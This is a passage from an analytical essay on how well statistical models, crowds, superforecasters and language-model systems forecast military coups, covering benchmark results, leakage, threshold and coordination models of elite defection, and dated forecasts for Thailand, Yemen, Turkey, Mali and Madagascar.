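Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, made three objections. The human scores date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, so they lacked two of the advantages the Good Judgment Project had identified. Many questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, have nothing to do with geopolitics. And the AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. The Institute itself had found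 a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices.

The Institute concedes that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but apparently had published no results by early December.

The copying objection has had the most thorough test. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of more than 420,000 forecasts on market questions, calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the price it was shown. The scores below use ForecastBench's index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), which gives a perfect forecaster 100 and one who always says 50% a score of 50.

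| Forecaster, August 2026 | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Dominus thinks it fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand, and on that test both did significantly better than the price. The superforecasters also saw the price, so copying it does not explain why a machine caught up with them.

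It does matter for coups, however, because if nobody is trading on a plot, there is no price to start from. Without one, the basic models did hardly better than answering 50% every time. Those models lack the search tools and other software of a system like Cassi's, so the 51.5 probably understates how well such a system would do. But the 76.6 may not carry over to a country that traders ignore.

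Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat both in September 2025 because they were more confident of a cut. This was a back-test on one of the most heavily traded subjects in the world, which is very different from forecasting a military coup in Mali.

### Professionals against bots

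Metaculus's tournaments avoid the problem of the old human baseline. In the spring 2026 contest, ten professionals and the ten best bots forecast the same 99 questions. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions and did not show them the professionals' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another.

For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. Zero means the teams did equally well. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest figure, published on 1 December.

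| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent to the professionals' 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The lead that Metaculus's professionals held in summer 2026 was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). In July, Good Judgment had said that they led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", which was a fair description of 2024 and 2025 but is no longer accurate.

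Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots didn't help; Wilson reports that a team of all 274 scored −12.08, far worse than the ten best bots.

Together, the two sets of results suggest that the best AI systems are roughly as good as very good human forecasters at forecasting general questions a few weeks or months ahead. The Metaculus evidence is stronger because both teams answered the same live questions.

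### Leakage

Live questions, whose outcomes are not yet known, help guard against leakage, where information about the outcome gets into a test that is supposed to exclude it. Training data that runs to 2025 includes many accounts of the 2023 coup in Niger. If a researcher asks a language model trained on that data to forecast the risk of a coup there as of July 2023, a high estimate may come from those accounts rather than from forecasting skill.

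Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, cite work showing that models asked to pretend ignorance do not behave like models that are ignorant. Leakage can also come through the search tool, if a website has updated an old article without changing its date. Lu checked for this by comparing 334 questions whose news came from a later, date-filtered search with 130 whose news was collected on the day the question opened. The models did about equally well on both, which suggests that the filter worked.

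Statistical models have a milder version of the problem. The Task Force team, for example, chose its variables using data from the years it then forecast. But a regression on infant mortality contains no record of a particular coup, such as the one in Niger. The IMF team could fairly test its random forest on the coups of 2020–22, but the same test would show almost nothing about a current language model's ability to forecast, because its training data includes accounts of those coups.

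This leaves only the few coups that happen after a model's training ends. The IMF test covered three years and included ten countries with coups, whereas developers replace their leading language models within months. A model would be long obsolete by the time there had been enough coups to score it meaningfully, so any track record will have to be for a forecasting system whose underlying models keep changing.

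### Political questions and rare events

None of the main tests gives a separate score for coups. The Forecasting Research Institute divides its results into dataset and market questions. Metaculus divides its spring results into yes-or-no, numeric and multiple-choice questions. (The bots were slightly behind on yes-or-no questions, the form that a question about a coup usually takes, and ahead on numeric ones, but the samples are small.)

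Language models' scores on general political questions may not show how well they forecast elite defection or irregular leadership change. Eleven of the twelve models that Lu tested did better on politics than on economics; o3's Brier scores were 0.120 and 0.135, respectively (lower is better). However, the political questions included when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate and how popular each would be in the polls. Polls and campaign announcements are public, but conspirators don't publish comparable information about their plans or support.

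*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), a smaller test that covers geopolitics separately, gave four models 25 questions on each topic. On geopolitics, without news articles, Claude 3.7 had a Brier score of 0.12, GPT-5 had 0.14, and GPT-4.1 had 0.40, even though GPT-4.1 got 88% of the answers right. GPT-4.1's two figures can't both come from the same probabilities if anything above 50% counts as a "yes", because the worst possible Brier score with 88% of answers on the right side of 50% is 0.34. The ranking of the models may still be sound, but the evidence for it is weak, given this apparent inconsistency and only 25 questions.

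Lu reports that two DeepSeek models gave no forecast on nine questions about China and Taiwan because the company's own service censored them. It makes sense to check for this before relying on a Chinese model for forecasts about the Chinese leadership.

The closest test to a leadership crisis used the war that began in late February 2026, when the US and Israel attacked Iran. Iran's supreme leader died, and his son Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded him. Li and colleagues chose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave five models news articles from before each moment, and asked them 42 questions in all. The models' training had ended before the war, so their training data could not include the outcomes.

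The score was one minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.79 on economic questions, such as whether gas prices would rise, and 0.67 on questions about political signalling and the leadership. They did fairly well on the questions about the succession (0.76) and worse on those about Iran's apology to its neighbours a few days later (0.61). GPT-5.4 scored 0.46 on the apology questions, lower than if it had always answered 50%.

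This supports the idea that leaders' intentions are harder for models to predict than the consequences of a closed gas plant. But it doesn't measure the difference well, because the political score is based on seven questions and the scoring method rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes that something is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.70 by saying 100%, but only 0.58 by saying 70%. Li and colleagues present the numbers as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning.

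There may also be some leakage of later news. The paper quotes an answer for 28 February that discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment, which the paper's timeline places on 3 March. Either the articles for 28 February included later news or the answer is filed under the wrong date.

The questions also don't cover elite defection, such as a commander changing sides. They cover whether the new leadership would escalate, whether the succession would lead to protests and whether a rebel army might form inside Iran.

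Coup attempts are also much rarer than the events in Metaculus's spring tournament. They occur in roughly 2% of country-years, whereas about a third of the tournament's yes-or-no questions resolved as "yes". Good performance on those questions is therefore weak evidence of skill at forecasting coups. Suppose that the true risk in every country is 2%, the professionals forecast 2%, and the bots forecast 1%, missing half of the risk. The bots lose 69 points when a coup happens and gain one when none happens, so on average they lose only 0.39 points a question. The margin of error in the spring tournament was about 3.6 points either way, so a tournament of that size could not detect the mistake even if every question were about a coup.

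### Adding a language model to an existing forecast

A government that already has a ranking from a statistical model needs to know whether a language model would improve it, and for this the language model does not have to be the better forecaster. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show why. Let g be the existing forecast, f the language model's forecast and λ the weight on their disagreement. The combined forecast is

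g + λ(f − g)

If y is the outcome (1 or 0), the best weight is the one that makes the average squared error as small as possible:

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

The weight is positive if the language model's forecast tends to be higher than the existing forecast when the existing forecast is too low. If the disagreements are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors, the weight is zero and the language model does not improve the forecast.

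A language model that overstates the risk of coups can still improve a statistical forecast if it identifies the countries most at risk. Suppose two of 100 countries will have a coup. A crude statistical model gives every country a 2% chance. A language model gives 62% to ten countries, including the two, and 2% to the rest. Alone, the language model forecasts much worse, with a Brier score of 0.034 against 0.020. But in a weighted average of the two forecasts, the best weight for the language model is 0.3, which lowers the 62% to 20%, the actual rate of coups among those ten countries. The combined forecast scores 0.016, better than either model alone.

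In a back-test on 4,974 questions, Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their best language model had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models, but combining four language models with those forecasts still improved them by 3.35%. On the 520 questions where the existing forecast came from statistical models, the Brier score fell from 0.174 to 0.169. Forecasts improved by a similar proportion on the 72 of these questions that used data on armed conflict, but that is too few questions to be sure of the result.

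These were open models without access to news, so a system that can search might add more. However, on a later set of 1,173 questions, the gain was similar in size but not statistically significant.

The language models helped most on questions that few people were forecasting. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. This is promising for countries that few forecasters follow, including many at high risk of a coup.

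But the weights have to come from past results. Tiwari and colleagues make no adjustment until they have 150 resolved questions. At a base rate of 2%, 150 country-years contain about three coup attempts, which is hardly enough to estimate a weight for coups alone. The language model should also make its forecast before it is given the existing one. When the researchers gave it the existing forecast first, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half.

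## The case that hidden loyalties defeat outside forecasts

Statistical models, human forecasters and language models all work from evidence that someone outside a plot can observe. Sceptics argue that outsiders cannot observe what matters most for a coup, namely what a few dozen officers and ministers privately want and what they expect one another to do. Their argument has four steps.

1. Insiders who would like the ruler gone pretend to be loyal.
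2. Each of them will defect only if he expects enough others to do so.
3. A small change in one person's private attitude can therefore decide whether almost nobody defects or almost everybody does.
4. Outsiders cannot see these attitudes and expectations, so they cannot forecast the outcome.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, uses the term preference falsification for expressing in public a preference that differs from one's private one. He uses it to explain why some revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Early in 1917 Lenin, speaking in Switzerland, predicted that his generation would die before revolution came to Russia. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the Iranian revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of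 1978 that the Shah would survive. The revolutionaries were wrong too, so poor intelligence work can't be the whole explanation.

In Kuran's model, people choose a side in public by adding up two things: the rewards of being known as a supporter, which grow with the number of other supporters, and the satisfaction of being honest. Let x be a person's private preference, from 0 (for the government) to 1 (for the opposition), and let S be the share of people he expects to back the opposition. He backs it himself when

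F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for siding with the opposition, f is the reward for siding with the government, and N is the value of honesty. An officer who detests the ruler needs fewer allies before he switches than one who mildly dislikes him. Some people's support also counts for more than others', as in Kuran's example of a lieutenant stationed in the capital and a peasant in a remote region.

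The model implies that two countries can look equally calm even though one is much closer to an upheaval. In two of Kuran's examples, nobody publicly backs the opposition at first. In one, expected support for the opposition would have to jump to over 50% before it began to grow on its own. In the other, a jump to just over 20% would be enough, and the whole population would then change sides. People who falsify their preferences dislike doing it, as Kuran told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview, and many are therefore ready to stop once it seems safe.

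Kuran put his conclusion in the title of a later article, *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). But his historical evidence doesn't show how common such surprises are, because he deliberately chose revolutions that nobody had anticipated. He compares this to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die of heart attacks. Such research can explain those deaths, but it doesn't show what share of all heart attacks a doctor would have predicted.

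Kuran's definition of a revolution excludes a coup that merely replaces one set of leaders with another, so applying his theory to coups extends it. Generals are few and know one another, so they can sound each other out in private and probably know more about each other's loyalties than the millions of citizens in Kuran's theory do. This doesn't help an outsider, since the generals have no reason to share what they learn.

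### Ten generals

The second and third steps come from sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), which defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before he does. Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people, but ten generals are enough to show how thresholds work.

Suppose the first of ten generals will defect whatever the others do. The second will defect once one other has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first general's defection is enough for the second, their two defections are enough for the third, and this continues until all ten have defected.

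If the second general's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first general still defects. But the second and third are both waiting for two defections and have seen only one, so nobody else defects. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and the number of defectors has fallen from ten to one.

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general rule that a cascade reaches everyone only if, for every number L from zero to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. The second set of generals breaks the rule at L = 1, because only one of them has a threshold of 1 or lower.

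Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to loyalty. If ten generals would each defect once one other general had, but none will go first, all ten stay at their posts. Yet they are more willing to defect than most of the generals in the chain that brought the ruler down.

The example is so fragile partly because the generals follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 people whose chance of acting rose smoothly as the number of participants approached their threshold. On average, people departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time. This removed most of the unpredictability, because a gap in the chain no longer stopped a cascade permanently.

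Similarly, suppose that each of the two generals waiting for two defections has a 20% chance of defecting after only one. The gap in the chain then reduces the ruler's risk without removing it, because there is a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) that at least one of them defects early. The rest follow after that if they keep to their thresholds.

This weakens the third step, but less for coups than for crowds, because the effect of randomness grows with the size of the group and a junta is small. Macy and Evtushenko also assume that people can change their minds and drop out, which is hard to do after joining a plot. They found that a little randomness can start a cascade in a group where nobody was willing to go first, and they suggest this may help explain the Arab Spring and the Soviet collapse.

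Lustick and Miodownik's *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020) tests Kuran's theory in a computer simulation. With some refinements to the theory, the simulation produced rare but sweeping cascades, whose likelihood depended on how much the simulated people knew about everyone else. This shows that hidden preferences can produce sudden collapses, but not how many real collapses they caused.

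### Coups as coordination games

Officers in a real coup often cannot see who has already defected, as the generals in the example can. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice is whatever he expects the others to choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

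Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, which Singh calls "making a fact". According to a review in Australian Outlook, plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined.

A little arithmetic shows why a bluff can work. Suppose an officer gains b if he joins a coup that succeeds, loses k if he joins one that fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. If p is his estimate of the chance of success, he should join when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × k, or

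p > k / (b + k)

If an officer would lose three times as much by joining a failed coup (k = 3) as he would gain by joining a successful one (b = 1), he needs to be 75% sure that the coup will succeed. But staying out is also dangerous if the winners purge officers who didn't help them. If being purged would mean a loss of c, he should join when p, the probability that the coup succeeds, is greater than k / (b + c + k). With c = 2, the threshold falls to 50%. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) has a model based on this fear, in which waverers rush to join a coup because the winners purge the losers.

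A radio broadcast that raises the officers' estimate from 45% to 55% could then lead a whole garrison to switch sides without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler. A published forecast might have the same effect. The sceptical argument is therefore stronger than Kuran's version, because even an outsider who knew every officer's true loyalties could still get the outcome wrong.

Singh also finds that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and rank is observable. High rank does not guarantee success, as the failed Soviet coup of 1991 showed, and it is of little use to a forecaster until the plotters have revealed themselves. By then it is largely clear who is attempting the coup and when, and the main uncertainty is whether they will win.

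### Global games

A coordination game can have two stable outcomes. If 40% of officers must join for a coup to succeed, and all of them know it, then it makes sense for everyone to join if they expect the others to, and for nobody to join if they expect the others to stay out. Someone who knew every fact about the country would still have no basis for predicting which will happen.

Global games are models that remove this ambiguity by giving each person slightly different private information. Let θ be the share of officers who must join for the coup to succeed. Each officer observes θ with a small error of his own and joins if his estimate is below some cutoff.

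The cutoff depends on an officer whose estimate falls exactly on it. He doesn't know whether the other officers' estimates are higher or lower than his. When the errors are very small, any share of them joining, from none to all, is equally likely from his point of view. The coup succeeds if that share is at least θ, so he puts the chance of success at 1 − θ. He is indifferent between joining and staying out when

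(1 − θ) × b = θ × k

which gives a critical value of θ* = b / (b + k). With b = 1 and k = 3, θ* is 0.25. A coup that needs fewer than a quarter of the officers succeeds, and one that needs more fails. The coup that needed 40% now has only one possible outcome, which is failure.

The outcome now depends on quantities that a forecaster could in principle estimate. If 25% of the officers would join the coup, a forecaster who thinks the required share is equally likely to be anywhere between 10% and 50% can put the chance of success at 37.5%. But the coup would succeed if it needed 24% of the officers and fail if it needed 26%, and no outsider can measure the requirement that precisely.

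The theory itself also has only limited support from the laboratory experiments cited by Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*. Models in which people reason only a few steps ahead often fit the participants' behaviour better. And if private information is too noisy relative to what everybody knows, the theory's own model can again have several outcomes.

Public information also helps elites coordinate. Casper and Tyson's *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014) models citizens deciding whether to protest and elites deciding whether to stage a coup. A large protest pools what many citizens know about the government, and every general who sees it knows that the others have seen it too. The elites therefore "overreact", giving the protest more weight than its information about the government alone would justify. An outsider can see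 the same protest, so the fourth step of the sceptical argument is too strong.

Baker and colleagues fitted a global game to the Cline Center's coup data for 1950–2021. Their model separates how attractive a coup is from how well the government could withstand one. Poverty, slow growth, a young regime and a lack of democracy were all associated with more attempts, but they explained little about which attempts succeeded. One likely reason is that there is less data on success, since only country-years with an attempt provide any.

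The model also estimates how much insiders know. The noise in their private information is about 1 to 1.75 times the variation in government strength that the country data leave unexplained. Baker and colleagues describe 1.75 as typical, but the coefficients in their tables imply values nearer 1. When combining his private information with the public record, an insider should give the private information half the total weight if the ratio is 1 and a quarter if it is 1.75. If either figure is right, an insider judging whether a coup would succeed has a smaller advantage over a well-read outsider than sceptics suggest.

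I would not put much weight on that estimate, however.

Baker and colleagues rely on a rough measure of how many people took part in each coup. They assume that under 10% of potential participants joined the events listed as conspiracies and over 90% joined those listed as popular. None of the 198 conspiracies succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 popular coups. But the Cline Center lists conspiracies separately from realized coups, so the lack of successes is probably due to how the category is defined. The model also assumes that an attempt happens whenever the average benefit of a coup is positive. This means that fear that others won't join can't prevent an attempt in the model, so the model can't be used to test the sceptics' claim that such fear often prevents attempts.

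### Plots that nobody detects

Sceptics can add that the coups in the historical record are disproportionately the well-hidden ones, because rulers tend to stop the plots they detect. Suppose 60 of 100 plots leave signs that an outsider could notice, and rulers stop 50 of those 60. If the other ten go ahead along with the 40 hidden plots, 40 of the 50 coup attempts will have been hidden from outsiders.

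Signs were visible in 60% of the plots (60 of 100) but in only 20% of the attempts (10 of 50). If a forecaster had raised an alarm at every sign, all 60 alarms would have correctly identified a plot. As forecasts of coup attempts, the same alarms would have a recall of 20% and a precision of 17% (10 of 60). A historian who studied only the attempts would conclude that plots rarely show visible signs.

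Nobody knows how large this effect is. About a quarter of the events on the Cline Center's list are conspiracies, but that is not the share of plots that rulers stop. The list can't include undiscovered plots that the plotters abandoned, and it may include some that governments invented. Powell and Thyne exclude plots, so a model trained on their data has no examples of the ones that rulers stopped.

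Plotters also choose when to act. Capozza argues that they act as soon as their chance of success justifies the risk of execution, so the success rate of coups reflects the odds plotters will accept and is weak evidence about the governments they attack. That would explain why about half of attempts succeed even as attempts have become rarer. Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, similarly treats the expected chance of success as a critical influence on whether anyone attempts a coup, and links that chance to the type of regime.

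This second kind of selection helps a forecaster who ranks countries by coup risk. If plotters hold back where a coup would probably fail, and their prospects depend partly on public facts such as the type of regime, then attempts will cluster in countries that an outsider can identify, even if the plots themselves are secret.

### What an outsider can still forecast

An outsider can estimate how often chains of defection occur without knowing any general's threshold. Suppose that a complete chain forms in one year out of 20 in poor countries with a recent coup, and in one year out of 200 elsewhere. A forecaster who says 5% for the first group and 0.5% for the second is calibrated and ranks the groups correctly, without knowing which general will move first. The IMF team's success in identifying most of the countries that had coups in 2020–22 would be hard to explain if hidden loyalties defeated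 every kind of forecast.

During the Arab Spring, the economist Daron Acemoglu told The Moscow Times (2011) that "by their very nature, these tipping points are not predictable," but he thought that a country's underlying potential for rebellion had some predictive power in critical periods. Sceptics have a much stronger case against predicting the month of a coup or the names of the defectors, because these depend on the exact chain of events.

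Protests are the most visible sign that a chain may be forming. Gerling's *Riots and the Window of Opportunity for Coup Plotters* studies 39 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1990 to 2007. Protests and coups could both result from a weak government, so Gerling uses variation in rainfall to isolate protests that had a separate cause. These protests made a coup attempt more likely. The method assumes that rainfall affects coups only through protests. This is debatable because a bad harvest could also leave a government unable to pay its soldiers.

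Baker and colleagues likewise find that protests in one year are associated with more coup attempts in the next. This gives useful early warning, but only a vague idea of when a coup might be attempted and no indication of who will defect. A protest reveals the protesters' thresholds. It also changes what the generals expect of one another, but their own thresholds stay hidden.

Troops' refusal to follow orders is more direct evidence, because it shows that somebody's threshold has been met. But the first refusal may reveal little about what comes next. Suppose an outsider thinks the second of the ten generals is equally likely to need one prior defection or two. The first general defects either way, so his defection leaves the odds at 50–50. A second defection would show that the chain is complete, but by then the other eight generals are about to follow.

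Real mutinies have left similarly little time. Days before the Russian monarchy fell in 1917, the British ambassador reported some disorders in the capital but "nothing serious", according to Kuran. Much of the Petrograd garrison mutinied on 12 March, and the Tsar abdicated on 15 March. In Mali in 2012, soldiers mutinied on 21 March and had seized power by the next morning. A few hours or days of warning may give an embassy time to tell its staff to stay indoors, but that is too late for most other decisions.

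## Do risk scores give usable warning of actual coups?

An accurate risk score could give an embassy months of warning before a coup, whereas a mutiny may give it only a few hours. The fairest test of a score's accuracy is to check forecasts that were recorded before the event. These are scarce, because much of what modellers present as successful prediction is back-testing, in which a model is applied to events that have already happened.

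### Thailand and Yemen

On 8 May 2014 Beger and colleagues gave the Political Instability Task Force their forecasts for April to September. They had run the Duke ensemble on data up to March to estimate each country's chance of any irregular leadership change in those six months. Ukraine ranked first at 28%, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina (19%), Yemen (10%), Egypt (7%) and Thailand (6%). The Thai army seized power on 22 May. None of the other four countries had an irregular change in the period, although Houthi rebels took Yemen's capital in September.

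Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), posted on the day of the coup, presented the coup as a forecasting success. The post ranked Thailand fourth, with about a 9% chance of irregular leadership change within six months, a figure later revised to 6%. A reader pointed out that 9% left a 91% chance of no such change. Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month forecast with a monthly base rate of 0.17%. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times the base rate, or six times using the revised figure.

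That is still a useful signal, but one hit is weak evidence that the probabilities were right. The top 20 probabilities on the revised list add up to 1.17, so the team should have expected about one event among those countries. If the probabilities were correct and the countries independent, there was a 72% chance of at least one. A list whose probabilities were all double the true values could easily have had a hit too.

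Thailand was also a fairly easy guess. Protests had gone on for six months, and their leaders had been asking the army to intervene since December. On 7 May, the day before the team delivered its report, the Constitutional Court removed Prime Minister Yingluck Shinawatra, which Beger and colleagues regarded as an irregular change in itself. Jay Ulfelder, who published yearly coup forecasts, had ranked Thailand tenth for 2014. Russ suspected that any reader of The Economist could have drawn up a similar list. He may have been right, but testing this would require a list that such a reader had written in advance.

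The team did worse on Yemen. Its forecasts for January to June 2015 put Burkina Faso first, at 5.8%, and Yemen 33rd. The team had listed seven countries to watch and then 25 more, so Yemen missed the second list by one place. President Hadi resigned in January, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March.

Yemen had ranked third for mid-2014, and Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* investigates why it fell so far. By restoring parts of the old set-up one at a time, the team found that Yemen ranked high only under three conditions together:

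- The data had to start in 2001. For 2015 the team had added the 1990s, when far fewer news reports were available for software to count, and had adjusted the models for the volume of news.
- The models had to be those of 2014. The 2015 versions lacked a few variables that were unavailable for the 1990s.
- The share of Yemen's population excluded from political power had to be about 20% after 2010. The original data ended in 2010 with a value of zero. A statistical procedure had filled in the later years, but its values changed from month to month, which is impossible for a yearly variable. The team replaced them with the last recorded value, zero.

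Yemen's high rank in 2014 therefore depended partly on a mistake, and correcting it helped push the country down the list just before its president lost power. The team acknowledges that the zero may also be wrong. Anyone comparing the two lists would have concluded that Yemen had become safer, but much of the difference came from changes to the data and models.

The 2015 version did react to events. Mass protests in August 2014 raised Yemen to ninth in the forecasts made in September, when the Houthis took the capital, but its rank then fell. A forecast based on data up to December could not account for the events of January 2015.

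### Turkey in 2016 and the forecast for 2017

After the failed coup in Turkey in July 2016, Ward and Beger tested whether their newer models would have predicted it (*Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, 2017). Using only data from earlier years, the models ranked Turkey 11th of 161 countries for risk of a failed coup attempt and 26th for risk of any attempt. They ran this back-test because the coup had happened, so it doesn't count as a warning.

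Turkey's 26th place is the relevant ranking, because nobody knows in advance whether a coup attempt will fail. According to Predictive Heuristics, Turkey had the world's only coup attempt in 2016. A government would therefore have had to watch the 26 highest-ranked countries to catch it, and 25 of those alarms would have been false.

The forecasts for 2017, by contrast, were published in January of that year. Burundi had the highest chance of an attempt, at 12%, and Turkey had 10%. Across all countries, Ward and Beger expected about five attempts, three of them successful. The clearest case that year was in Zimbabwe, where the army forced out Robert Mugabe in what *Africa may experience a new wave of coups* (2021) calls a "military assisted transition". If that was the only attempt, the forecast was much too high, because with five expected there would be one or none only about 4% of the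 time.

Ward and Beger had said that their total was probably too high. They had trained their models mostly on decades with five to ten attempts a year, but there had been only two to four a year since 2001. Their estimates were too high even in the lower half of the ranking. The United States ranked 103rd, partly because its infant mortality is high for a rich country, and its estimated chance of a coup attempt was 2%, compared with an average of 1.2% for all countries in the 2010s.

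The ranking may still be sound, but a reader who takes a 10% forecast literally will overreact.

### Holding the list for ten years

Predictive Heuristics reports the longest test of these coup models, covering 2010–2019. It is a back-test, but it scores every country in every year, so nobody could select only the successful forecasts.

| | Any attempt | Successful coup | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
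| AUC-ROC | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| AUC-PR | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Base rate | 0.012 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Country-years with an event | 18 | 10 | 9 |

The AUC-PR of 0.047 matters more than the AUC-ROC of 0.810 to someone who has to act on the list. It means that precision averaged about 5% across the attempts.

To catch half of the 18 attempts, a foreign ministry would need about 190 alarms over the decade, or 19 countries a year, assuming that precision at that point equals the average. Nine alarms would be right, roughly one a year, and about 180 would be wrong. Officials would not know at the start of the year which of the 19 alarms was correct.

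This is about four times better than picking countries at random. It is probably good enough to help an analyst choose which countries to read about every week, but it is far too imprecise to warn a president that his guards are about to turn on him.

The ministry should also check which countries are missing from the forecasts, since a country's absence doesn't mean its risk is low. The 2017 forecasts covered 161 of 195 states, and about 30% of the coup attempts since 1960 had dropped out of the data, mostly because figures such as GDP were unavailable. Many of the gaps were in newly independent states, where coups were especially likely.

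Sudden rises in a country's score can give more information about timing. The student project at LSE measures how far a country's risk is above its own historical average. In 2024 Haiti's score was 1.57 standard deviations above its average, weeks before what the project counts as a coup. But if scores are normally distributed, about 6% of countries will be that far above their average in any year, producing about nine false alarms among 150 stable countries. A score can also change because someone has changed the data, as happened with Yemen.

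### CoupCast's forecasts for Chad and Mali

Coups became more frequent from 2020, which gave forecasters many more events to predict. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that in 2021 CoupCast, which was publishing monthly estimates at the time, predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali. In April of that year, Chad's president died fighting rebels and the army installed his son in breach of the constitution. In May, Malian officers staged their second coup in nine months.

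The newsletter gives no probabilities and doesn't say which other countries CoupCast rated as highly, so the claim can't be scored as it stands. According to CoupCast, the estimates up to August 2021 are in the REIGN data files, which anyone can check for false alarms as well as hits. Mali was easy to predict after its coup in August 2020, but Chad was harder because a death in battle set off the takeover.

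Mali also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a forecast came true. In May 2022, its junta announced that it had stopped a coup attempt. Observers doubted the claim because the allegations were vague and they had seen no troop movements. IGCC's *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali* notes that CoupCast had estimated a significant risk that month. The estimate was a reasonable warning if the plot was real, but if the junta invented it, the high score made a false story more believable.

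CoupCast was right about the level of coup risk in Guinea-Bissau, but its forecast of the trend was doubtful. After the election that brought Umaro Sissoco Embaló to power in 2020, it put the country's risk above the average for sub-Saharan Africa and forecast a slow decline, The Conversation reported. Embaló survived a coup attempt in February 2022, and the army removed him in November 2025.

### Madagascar, October 2025

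By 2025, forecasting crowds had the best record of dated forecasts. Two had open questions that covered the fall of Madagascar's president, Andry Rajoelina. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024) covered the next six months and stayed open for more than a year. Good Judgment Open's *Before 7 April 2026, will Andry Rajoelina either flee Madagascar* (2025) was about whether he would flee or cease to be president.

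Violent protests over living conditions broke out in late September. Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protesters, many of them young people who called themselves Gen Z, kept demanding his resignation. Good Judgment Open posted its question on 6 October. On 11 October an elite army unit, CAPSAT, sided with the protesters. The next day Rajoelina declared that a coup was under way and fled.

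International IDEA's *Military takes power as President Rajoelina is impeached* (2025) reports that the National Assembly impeached Rajoelina on 14 October for leaving the country. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, immediately announced that his unit had taken power. The constitutional court handed him the presidency, and he took office on 17 October.

When Rajoelina fled Madagascar, RAND's crowd forecasters put the chance of a successful coup anywhere in Africa at 28%. Their estimate had been much higher a year earlier.

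| Forecasts made up to | Final crowd forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2024 | 53% |
| 1 November 2024 | 51% |
| 1 December 2024 | 54% |
| 1 January 2025 | 49% |
| 1 February 2025 | 43% |
| 1 March 2025 | 45% |
| 1 April 2025 | 41% |
| 12 October 2025 | 28% |

Africa had no successful coup between August 2023 and October 2025, so the first seven forecasts covered six-month periods without one. The crowd's estimates were high during those periods and lowest when a coup came. Scoring only the final forecast in each row gives an average Brier score of 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Because the periods overlap, the eight forecasts provide much less evidence than eight independent tests would.

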